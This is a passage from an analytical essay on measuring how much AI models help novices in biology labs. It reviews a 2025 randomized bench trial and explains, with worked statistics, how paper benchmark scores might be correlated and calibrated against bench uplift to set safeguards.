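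The study had few participants for its number of tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. With only ten people answering the questions, a few who were unusually good or bad at using AI could have skewed the results.

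The fourfold gain may also have started from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, reports accuracies of 5% without models and 17% with them. That is a 3.4-fold gain, so these numbers may be rounded or calculated differently from the headline figure. If they are roughly right, novices with models still got most answers wrong.

Even so, the lowest plausible gain on the written tasks (2.63) is about the same as the highest plausible gain on a typical bench task (2.62). Part of this difference arises because 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so models could not have raised that rate by a factor of more than about 1.8. But success rates for virus production and RNA measurement were low enough to allow a fourfold gain, and the observed ratios were only about 1.5.

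Like the bench participants, the novices in the written study had to operate the models themselves, and they still gained a great deal. Something about the laboratory work must therefore account for much of the gap. It could be the physical work, or the lack of a well-written question that contains the relevant facts.

### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Cloning was the only task on which the model group did worse. This is odd because participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable method for joining them before starting the hands-on work, and a model ought to be able to help with those choices.

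Many participants requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports this finding, which a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND made by going back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. The original count had suggested a failure of manual skill, because 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly, yet only 12 finished the task.

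| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a workable method | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% (12 of 56) | up to 41% (12 of 29) |

The recount was based on what each person used in their last attempt. By this count, 27 people had the wrong pieces and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Regardless of manual skill, only 29 people could have succeeded.

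The models were responsible for at least some of these mistakes. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. This is roughly what we would expect if the models helped novices start sooner without improving their choices. The comparison may be unreliable, though, because it counted requests, and the recount found that requests were a poor guide to what people used.

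The 41% is an upper estimate because the 29 people with a workable plan may have been more careful or capable than the others, who would then have failed more often at the hands-on step even with a good plan. If the others would have done equally well, correct advice for all 60 people would have produced about 25 successes, or 32% of the model group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who succeeded. Bad advice could therefore have hidden a substantial benefit in this task. However, to count towards the main outcome, a person also had to complete cell culture and virus production.

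Manual difficulty could also explain many of the failures in the recount. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 17 did not finish. Some may have run out of time, but many must have made mistakes at the bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems right for the cloning task, where so many people failed because of a bad plan. However, they assessed the quality of the advice, and nobody tested the better advice in a laboratory.

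### How far inexperience protects

A common reading of the trial is that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge. On this view, even with excellent instructions from a model, they will still contaminate the cells, misjudge how the cells look or lose the sample. If so, scores on written protocols could keep rising for years without much changing what an untrained person can do.

Some of the participants' own reports support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone perform a physical technique is a good way to learn it, and text is often a poor substitute.

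In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists argue that people who rely on this barrier treat very different skills as one. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques, such as handling liquids and keeping a work area sterile, in days with supervision or weeks without it. Running a whole protocol in the right order and recognising common failures take weeks to months to learn, and diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years to learn. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

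They also point out that many people have those skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some of them in high school, enter the engineering-biology competition iGEM each year. This shows that the skills are not rare or especially hard to learn. The figures are weaker evidence about someone working alone, because most of those students had teachers, who can see mistakes that a novice would not think to describe to a chatbot.

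The trial is better evidence on that point, and it doesn't fully support either side. Of the people with no model and no teacher, 55% succeeded at cell culture, which is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. The organisers had expected far fewer. Models also made the clearest difference on this task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is useless for hands-on work. But only 9 of 153 people completed all three core tasks; getting several techniques to work in the same few weeks is much harder than learning one.

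Time is probably the most important difference between the trial and the situation that worries SecureBio. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, 156 hours is barely enough to learn to run a protocol reliably, let alone to troubleshoot one. Someone with a year to spend would presumably get further than these participants did. More time could have increased the uplift, if the model group's lead at the intermediate steps had turned into more completed projects, or reduced it, if the internet group had caught up. An eight-week trial cannot show which would happen, and inexperience that delays people for two months is not much of a safeguard against someone willing to spend longer.

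### How well people used the models

The participants may also have got less help from the models than was available. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). 40% of the group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is an obvious way to show a model what has gone wrong in a dish of cells.

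There is a close parallel in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), AI models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of written medical scenarios. Members of the public who used the same models identified them in less than 34.5%, which was no better than people without the models. The task required no manual skill, and the drop in performance arose somewhere in the conversation between the person and the model.

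Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, so the novices must sometimes have rejected a correct answer or failed to ask for one.

Hong and colleagues found that neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted who would succeed at cell culture in the bench trial. They take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use brings better results, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. It is compatible with heavy users having anything from somewhat lower to well over twice the odds of success. Heavy use is also hard to interpret, because it may be a sign of skill at working with AI or of being stuck.

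People in the model group also lost confidence in the models as the trial went on, while people in the internet group grew more convinced that a model would have helped them. The model group may have been disappointed by weeks of bad advice, or may not have learned how to get good advice.

Poor use is hard to separate from wrong advice because a vague question often produces a wrong answer. METR suspects that trials like this one may understate what models can do for people in the real world, partly because many participants are slow to learn how to use the models. The improvement in 2026 models matters here because a model that answers badly written questions well is more useful to novices, even if they learn nothing about prompting.

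Of the four explanations, the small number of successes most limits what the headline result can show, because even a doubling of the odds would have gone undetected. Wrong advice has the strongest direct evidence, but only for cloning. Poor use probably contributed to the wrong advice and to the disappointing results elsewhere. Lack of manual skill clearly mattered too, since 17 people failed with a workable plan, but the trial gives little reason to think it was the only barrier or a permanent one.

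### Trained staff and newer models

When trained people do the physical work, a failure is more likely to be caused by the model's advice. In December 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard cloning protocol. Red Queen Bio's scientists tested the changes on harmless material and gave the results to the model, which then proposed more. Together, the changes made the protocol yield 79 times as many correct products from the same amount of starting DNA.

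Novices had gained nothing from models on this same general kind of work a few months earlier, but they had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of their trial. A model that could improve a cloning protocol 79-fold with competent staff could clearly do more than the novices got from models that summer.

The experiment does not measure uplift, though. It had no comparison group of scientists trying to improve the same protocol without GPT-5, and making a working protocol more efficient is different from helping a beginner complete one. Skilled staff also make it easier for a model to succeed by trial and error. If they carry out each proposal properly and measure the result accurately, the model can discard most of its ideas and build on the few that work. A novice whose experiment fails often can't tell whether the problem was the idea or the execution.

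A more recent result has a similar limitation. According to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), a Chinese press report, Anthropic's Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. A laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 (about 8%) met the target for binding. That success rate may be very useful to a drug company that can test hundreds of designs, but it is little evidence of how well the same model could guide one inexperienced person through a single experiment.

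No public randomized trial appears to have tested 2026 models with novices at the bench. This is not very surprising, since the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Evidence about newer models comes mostly from computer-based tests and from experienced scientists.

One such test suggests that the models still have trouble when nobody tells them what to look for. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 points in real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next step. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

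An experienced scientist can supply a hint like that, and a novice generally can't. The test may be a little harsh, since a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only good one. But if the pattern holds at the bench, 2026 models may help trained users considerably more than untrained ones. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that even researchers, who use AI a lot, get less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere.

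The results of the 2025 trial may already be out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened, mostly within 15 months of publication. Most of the findings that disappeared were about errors that newer models no longer make, such as inventing citations. The wrong advice in the cloning task looks like an error of that kind, but a better model would remove the participants' difficulties with cells and equipment only if it could teach people to do the bench work.

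## Correlation: when a better score means better results at the bench

Four new frontier models came out while researchers were running the 2025 trial. Bench trials can't keep up, so METR proposes running large ones perhaps twice a year to check how far developers can trust the written tests they run on every model in between. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* similarly suggests finding "correlates of uplift", test results that rise and fall with uplift, and using them to estimate what a new trial would show. The name comes from vaccine research, where an easily measured immune response can stand in for protection against disease.

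Both plans need paper scores to correlate with uplift. A correlation coefficient, *r*, describes how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The claim that scores correlate with bench results is ambiguous until someone specifies whether each point is a model, a person or a task.

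### Models, people and tasks

A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how paper scores correlate with uplift across models. Each data point is one model's paper score and the uplift that model gives to similar people on the same bench tasks. If the correlation is strong, higher-scoring models tend to give more uplift, so a new model's score is evidence of how much uplift it gives. A trigger depends on this correlation because it treats models that score above a threshold differently from those below it.

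The correlation across people shows whether those who use a model more, or use it better, succeed more often. Hong and colleagues estimated it for the cell culture task, but too imprecisely to tell whether heavier users did better. A more precise estimate wouldn't have helped a developer much, because everyone in that group had the same models available, and the differences among them came mostly from the people rather than the models.

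The correlation across tasks shows whether people using models do best on the tasks where models alone score best. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this correlation is weak even on written tests. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the best model alone scored 21% and novices using models scored 28%, though a few participants found some of the questions online, which may have helped. A correlation across tasks could help researchers decide which tests to write, but they can't use it to rank models, because all models might do well on the same tasks and badly on the same others.

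The 2025 trial could not estimate the correlation across models because participants moved freely among them, so it provided at most one data point. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 for 32.6% and Anthropic's Claude for 25.7%, and two new models became available before the trial ended. Comparing the people who preferred Gemini with those who preferred Claude would not solve the problem, because participants chose their own models. For instance, someone who is stuck may switch, which would make the last model they tried look worse than it is. Letting people switch was still a sensible way to find out whether AI helps novices at all, because a real novice could also switch.

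A second possible data point comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) compared a single reasoning model with the internet alone. The participants were employees who had never worked in a wet lab, and they tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a test protein. This pilot was small, and its task and participants differed from those in the 2025 trial, so any difference in uplift between the two studies could have many causes besides the models' scores.

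Business researchers have run the kind of experiment that biosecurity lacks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with none. Having a model raised the average grade for their work from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7. Models trained with more computing power did better work on their own, but the quality of people's work with them stayed flat. Each year of model progress did cut the time a task took by about 8%.

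So in the same experiment, the correlation across models was close to zero for one outcome but not for another. Merali thinks that people stopped once their work was good enough. That is plausible for a half-hour office task with a bonus for any grade of 5 or above, but less likely at the bench, where a sample that is nearly good enough still fails. Even so, the result shows that a model can get much better at working alone without improving the work of the people who use it.

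### What medicine requires of a proxy

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. They often want to know whether a drug prevents deaths, but counting deaths takes years, so they use a surrogate endpoint, which is something quicker to measure, such as blood pressure or tumour growth.

The standard warning is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which ran from 1986 to 1989 in 27 centres with more than 1,700 patients. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many premature heartbeats were more likely to die. Certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, reasonably expecting them to save lives. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo, and found that the drugs increased the death rate.

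The extra heartbeats were correlated with death across patients, but the correlation didn't predict what would happen when a drug removed them. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* warns against relying on simple patient-level correlations because they ignore which treatment each patient received.

Written protocol tests could mislead in the same way. People who can find the error in a protocol without help have usually spent time in a laboratory, so they would probably do well at the bench too. A model that supplies the answer raises a novice's written score without giving the novice that experience. The heart drugs also had dangerous effects that the count of extra beats did not measure, and a model can likewise affect bench work in ways that a written test does not measure, such as by making people confident in bad advice. In Zhang and colleagues'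 study, novices using models were right only about 45% of the time when they reported complete certainty.

**Prentice's criteria.** In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out conditions that a surrogate should meet. The most demanding, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, is that it must capture the treatment's full effect on the true outcome. If *T* is the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, this means

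P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

In words, once researchers know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient had does not help them predict the outcome. For AI, *Z* is the model, *S* is its paper score and *T* is success at the bench. The criterion then requires any two models with the same score to give the same people the same chance of success.

This is very unlikely to hold exactly. Two models could tie on a text-only test while one is much better at interpreting a photograph of unhealthy cells or answering a badly worded question. They may not even be equally good at the skill the test is meant to measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences from simple features such as a sequence's length, so one model may need real skill to reach a score that another reaches by simple pattern-matching.

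Paper scores are also a weaker proxy than blood pressure. Doctors measure blood pressure in the patient after treatment, whereas a paper score measures the model before anyone has used it. That makes it more like a drug's effect on cells in a dish, a comparison SecureBio also makes. The closest equivalent to blood pressure would be a novice's score on written questions while using the model, which could then be compared with the same novice's results at the bench. Zhang and colleagues measured novices' written scores and Hong and colleagues measured bench results, but in different people.

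**The trial-level *R*².** *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as still conceptually important but of limited practical use. One reason is that a single trial seldom has enough patients to check them. The statisticians Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues developed an approach that uses many trials instead. In the basic version, described in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, each trial is one point on a graph of the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome. Researchers fit a line and calculate *R*², the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the line explains.

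Applied to AI models, the line would be

uplift = *a* + *b* × score + error

with one point for each model that researchers had tested in a randomized trial. *R*² is the square of *r*, so a correlation of 0.9 means that scores explain 81% of the variation in uplift. In *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, lung cancer researchers classed an *R*² above 0.9 as excellent, above 0.75 as very good, above 0.5 as good, above 0.25 as moderate, and anything lower as poor. These bands are conventions, and they were meant for deciding whether to trust a drug, where the costs of error are different.

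The **surrogate threshold effect** is the smallest effect on a surrogate from which researchers can infer a real effect on the true outcome. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* describes it for cancer trials. A high *R*² doesn't show how large this threshold is.

Suppose, for illustration, that an old model gives no uplift, that each extra point of paper score adds 0.4 percentage points of uplift on average, and that 95% of models fall within 8 percentage points of this line. A model that scores 20 points higher than the old one then has a predicted uplift of 8 percentage points, with a likely range of 0 to 16. The threshold effect is therefore 20 points of paper score, since a smaller gain would be compatible with no uplift. If dangerous uplift starts at 10 percentage points, the developer would need a gain of 45 points in paper score to be confident that a model had reached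 that level.

This threshold protects patients from useless drugs because it demands strong evidence of a benefit. A developer worried about false negatives would also look at the upper end of the range. In the same example, a gain of 5 points has a predicted uplift of 2 points and a likely range of −6 to 10, so dangerous uplift is already hard to exclude. For gains between 5 and 45 points, the score doesn't settle whether there is dangerous uplift, and the right decision depends on the trigger probability for the safeguard.

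### How far paper scores have got

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* sets out three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The lowest is biological plausibility. The next is an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individuals, and the highest is an association, across randomized trials, between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome. As surrogates for bench results, written-protocol scores clearly meet the lowest level, since good advice ought to help someone whose experiment has failed. There is little evidence at the middle level and essentially none at the highest.

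*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers, focusing mainly on what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner treats connecting the two as work that researchers still have to do. SecureBio, which makes several of the tests, also accepts that the link between test performance and potential harm is poorly understood.

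The distance between written scores and bench results probably depends on who does the physical work. In an earlier essay, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Turner compared the bench trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues and concluded that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. He pointed out that the physical barriers would largely disappear if a novice used AI to design an experiment and then had trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. A better design might then lead quite directly to a better result, and scores could correlate with results much more strongly than they do for a novice working alone. If so, a correlation measured in novices working alone would underestimate how well scores predict results in this more worrying case.

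### How many models a trial would need

Even a striking correlation means little if it comes from a handful of models. Suppose researchers measured the uplift from five models and found a correlation of 0.9 with their paper scores. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty by converting *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. Here *z* is 1.47 and the standard error is 0.71, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.09 to 2.86. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is 0.09 to 0.99. In the lung cancer researchers' terms, the proxy could be anything from poor to excellent.

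| Models tested | 95% interval if *r* = 0.9 | The same interval as *R*² | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 461 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.95 | 846 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 1,616 |

The last column assumes 77 people for each model, as in the 2025 trial's model group, and one shared comparison group of 76 people without a model. Sharing the comparison group saves money without changing the correlation, because if that group happens to do unusually well, every model's uplift falls by the same amount.

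METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. That is true if the model is just another option for participants, but comparing models requires a separate group for each. Splitting the original 77 people among five models would leave about 15 per model, and at the 2025 success rate, an average of fewer than one person per group would complete the core tasks. At that trial's average cost per participant, a five-model version would cost about $5.7 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because most costs are fixed.

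Chance also adds error to each point. If about 15% of people succeed in a group of 77, the standard error of that rate is roughly 4 percentage points. If the models' true uplifts have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a true correlation of 0.9 would tend to appear as about 0.7, because part of the measured difference between models would be luck. Outcomes that use more information, such as the number of steps each person completed, would reduce this error.

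Two trials a year, each testing one model, would take two and a half years to produce five data points. Testing several models at once would be faster and would also reduce a problem unrelated to sample size.

### When everything improves together

Newer models score higher on nearly every test. They also tend to be better at interpreting images, handling long conversations and understanding vague questions, and the people using them have had more practice with AI. If any of these factors increases uplift, uplift and written-test scores will both rise over time. They will then be correlated even if the ability the written test measures makes no difference at the bench.

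The invented figures below show how badly this can mislead. They cover five models released at regular intervals, and the last two columns give each model's distance from the straight-line trend over time.

| Order of release | Paper score | Uplift (percentage points) | Score against trend | Uplift against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1.5 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 26 | 5 | −4 | +1 |
| 3 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
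| 4 | 54 | 7 | +4 | −1 |
| 5 | 58 | 10.5 | −2 | +0.5 |

The correlation between score and uplift is 0.9. But models that score high for their date have low uplift for their date, and the correlation between these two date-adjusted measures, shown in the last two columns, is −1. A developer choosing between two models of the same age would therefore have more reason to worry about the one with the lower score.

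Even if scores and uplift correlate only because both rise over time, a much higher score still indicates a newer model, and therefore more uplift, as long as the trend continues. But the release date would be just as informative, and nobody would need to run the test. The score is supposed to help when the date doesn't, such as when two models are released in the same month or a developer has removed biology papers from a model's training data.

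The best way to separate improvements in the models from users' growing experience with AI is to assign people at random to old and new models during the same period, as Merali did, and to include models of similar age with very different scores. It would still be hard to establish which ability matters, because many benchmark scores are highly correlated across domains, as METR observes. A model that is good at virology questions is usually good at programming too, so its virology score may mostly reflect general ability.

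### When scores or outcomes reach their limits

A ceiling can have the opposite effect and hide a real relation. If five models all score between 94% and 97% on a test, the differences between their scores are mostly noise and will hardly correlate with anything, even if one model gives five times as much uplift as another. Biology tests have this problem in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and found that all the publicly described ones had quickly become saturated, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills.

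Researchers can partly get around this by focusing on the hardest questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, which jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models but some difficult ones still do, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. A correlation study should probably use those tasks instead of the overall score. It would also have to test whether they are in fact more relevant.

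Outcomes can also reach a ceiling, and a recent study of programmers shows how easily this could mislead. When a US export control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a leading coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users on GitHub, where programmers propose changes to software. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes accepted, or "merged", within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Five ordinary upgrades to higher-scoring models made no clear difference either.

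Hua's data show that the better model had little effect on the share of changes merged, but not that benchmark scores are unrelated to useful work. Before the upgrades, programmers who later switched were already getting 94.5% of their changes merged, so the rate could hardly rise. Merging is also a poor measure of quality, since 95% of a sample of 2,019 changes had been merged by the person who proposed them. A difference in the quality or difficulty of the work could easily have gone unnoticed.

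The 2025 bench trial had the reverse problem. Only about 6% of people completed the core tasks, so a weak model and a fairly good one might have looked the same. To compare models, a trial needs tasks that a fair number of people complete and some fail.

### Whether a modest correlation is enough

One could object that this standard is too high. A narrow filter imposes little burden and missing a dangerous model could be disastrous, so a developer shouldn't need an *R*² of 0.9 before acting on a score.

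We can check this using the two safeguards from the earlier example. The developer starts with a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that probability must rise to 6.25% to justify the narrow filter or 62.5% to justify the broad block. The table shows how many standard deviations above average a model's score must be to justify each safeguard. It assumes that scores and uplift both follow bell curves across models, that the 5% of models with the most uplift count as dangerous, and that the developer knows the correlation.

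| Correlation across models | Score that justifies the narrow filter | Score that justifies the broad block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 above average | 19.6 above average |
| 0.3 | 0.6 above average | 6.5 above average |
| 0.6 | 0.7 above average | 3.2 above average |
| 0.9 | 1.1 above average | 2.0 above average |

The reply is right about the filter. With a correlation of just 0.3, a model has to score only 0.6 standard deviations above average to qualify, which about a quarter of models would do. The same correlation is useless for the block, because a model would have to score 6.5 standard deviations above average, and no real model will. Even with a correlation of 0.6, fewer than one model in a thousand would qualify for the block.

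However, a modest correlation gives much better grounds for applying the filter to high-scoring models than for leaving it off the rest. At a correlation of 0.3, about half of the dangerous models would score too low to trigger even this cheap safeguard, compared with fewer than one in ten at 0.9.

The published estimates of the possible loss make this worse, since they put the filter's trigger probability below 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, a model that scored one standard deviation below average would still have about a 2% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should apply the filter to that model too. The size of the possible loss and the initial 5% estimate then justify the filter for almost any new model, and the score contributes very little. A developer who wants to use scores to decide on a more expensive safeguard, such as a broad block, needs a strong correlation across models,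 which a trial of five models could not establish.

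## Calibration: turning a score into a probability

A developer could use a strong correlation between scores and uplift to infer that one model probably gives more uplift than another, but not whether either gives enough to be dangerous. To compare a model with a trigger, the developer needs the probability that a model with its score gives dangerous uplift.

Statisticians call the first property discrimination and the second calibration. A test discriminates well if dangerous models usually score higher than harmless ones. The probabilities a developer derives from the scores are calibrated if each one matches the share of dangerous models among those assigned that probability. The table shows four groups of 100 invented models and uses the trigger probabilities from the earlier example (6.25% for the narrow filter and 62.5% for the broad block).

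| Paper score | Developer's estimate of danger | Dangerous models out of 100 | Safeguard chosen on the estimate | Safeguard actually justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 1 | Narrow filter | None |
| 55 | 30% | 3 | Narrow filter | None |
| 70 | 60% | 8 | Narrow filter | Narrow filter |
| 85 | 90% | 20 | Broad block | Narrow filter |

The estimates put the groups in the right order, and their correlation with the true frequencies is 0.96. But every estimate is at least four times too high, and the developer chooses the wrong safeguard for three of the four groups.

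Miscalibration is easy to fix once someone knows the true frequencies, because the developer can replace 90% with 20%, 60% with 8% and so on. Poor discrimination is harder to fix. Of the 400 models, 32 are dangerous, so a developer who gave every model an 8% probability would be calibrated but could not tell a model that scored 40 from one that scored 85.

### What a calibration study would need

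A realistic study would test a few models at the bench, fit a line relating score to uplift, and use it to predict the uplift from a new model, since nobody is likely to test 100 models at each score.

The researchers would first have to define dangerous uplift as a bench outcome, such as Righetti's threshold of a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of graduates able to make a virus. The pass mark matters a great deal. In the 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues also recorded an easier milestone for each task. On virus production, the model group was ahead at the full pass mark but slightly behind at the milestone. On cloning, it was behind at the full pass mark but ahead at the milestone.

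The study also has to specify who is using the models, for how long and with what other resources. It needs models with a wide range of scores. Hong and colleagues chose models that did best on tests such as ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. That is sensible for a trial designed to detect uplift, but fitting a calibration line also requires some models with mediocre scores.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot with programmers, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A laboratory study could copy the fixed task and random assignment, but it would need more than two models and a group working without AI, which the pilot lacked.

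Finally, the study should report a prediction interval, which is the range in which the result for a new model will probably fall. Suppose researchers have tested five models, with scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The fitted line starts at zero uplift for a score of 30 and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point of score. Results scatter around it with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, which is about what chance alone would produce with 77 people per model. For a new model with score *x*, the 95% prediction interval is

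predicted uplift ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *m*)² / *S*)

Here *s* is the scatter, *n* is the number of models tested, *m* is their average score, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances of their scores from that average. The multiplier *t* is 3.18 for five models and 2.10 for twenty. The 1 under the root represents the new model's own scatter, which remains however many models the researchers test. The last term grows as the new score moves away from the scores of the models already tested. This is a problem for developers because a new frontier model often scores higher than all its predecessors.

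A model that scores 80 has a predicted uplift of 10 points. The interval around this prediction runs from −8 to 28 with five models tested, and from 0 to 20 with twenty models spread evenly over the same scores. The next table converts such predictions into the probability that a trial of the new model would find at least 10 points of uplift, which is counted here as dangerous.

| Score of the new model | Predicted uplift | Probability of danger, five models tested | Probability of danger, twenty models tested |
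|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 points | 9% | 4% |
| 50 | 4 points | 13% | 8% |
| 80 | 10 points | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 12 points | 61% | 65% |

After the smaller study, the developer should apply the narrow filter even to a model that scores 40. Its predicted uplift is only 2 points, but a study of five models is too small to show that an uplift of 10 points is unlikely. After the larger study, the developer would not need to apply the filter to that model. The larger study would also justify the broad block for a model that scores 90, which the smaller study narrowly fails to do.

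### Forecasts in place of bench data

No one has run a calibration study like this for biology, so for now the best substitute is to ask people what they expect. In cybersecurity, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used a workshop of experts to link scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to probabilities in a risk model. It presents the result as a preliminary demonstration that could give indicative estimates for future models.

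*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more elaborate procedure in which experts consider each part of a risk scenario at five levels of AI capability, each represented by a benchmark task. The experts independently give a best guess and an interval, discuss their answers as a group, and then estimate again. The researchers combine the second set of estimates. This may reduce overconfidence, but nobody can tell whether the final probabilities are calibrated without comparing them with real outcomes.

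The 2025 bench trial made one such comparison possible. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Each ratio below is one median divided by the other, and brackets show 95% intervals.

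| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% (2.8% to 14.5%) | 5.2% (2.0% to 12.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with models. Their median of 27% is more than twice the top of the trial's interval, and even the superforecasters' 16% is above it. Their 12% for the internet group was high but compatible with the result.

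The trial is consistent with the forecast that models would multiply success by 2.25, because that ratio lies inside the trial's interval. For example, true success rates of 4% without models and 9% with them would fit both. Whether the forecast failed therefore depends on how a developer defines dangerous uplift. If the developer defines it as 10 extra percentage points, relying on the forecasters would have led to a false positive, because they predicted 15 points, which the trial nearly ruled out. If the developer defines it as doubling the success rate, the trial was too small to show that the forecasters were wrong.

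The virologists were the furthest from the actual success rates, yet their ratio of 1.3 almost equals the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated by pooling all the tasks. With only 17 virologists, this may well be luck, but people who know the work may be able to judge the relative benefit of AI well while badly misjudging how hard a beginner will find the tasks.

### What the result did to estimates of risk

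Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

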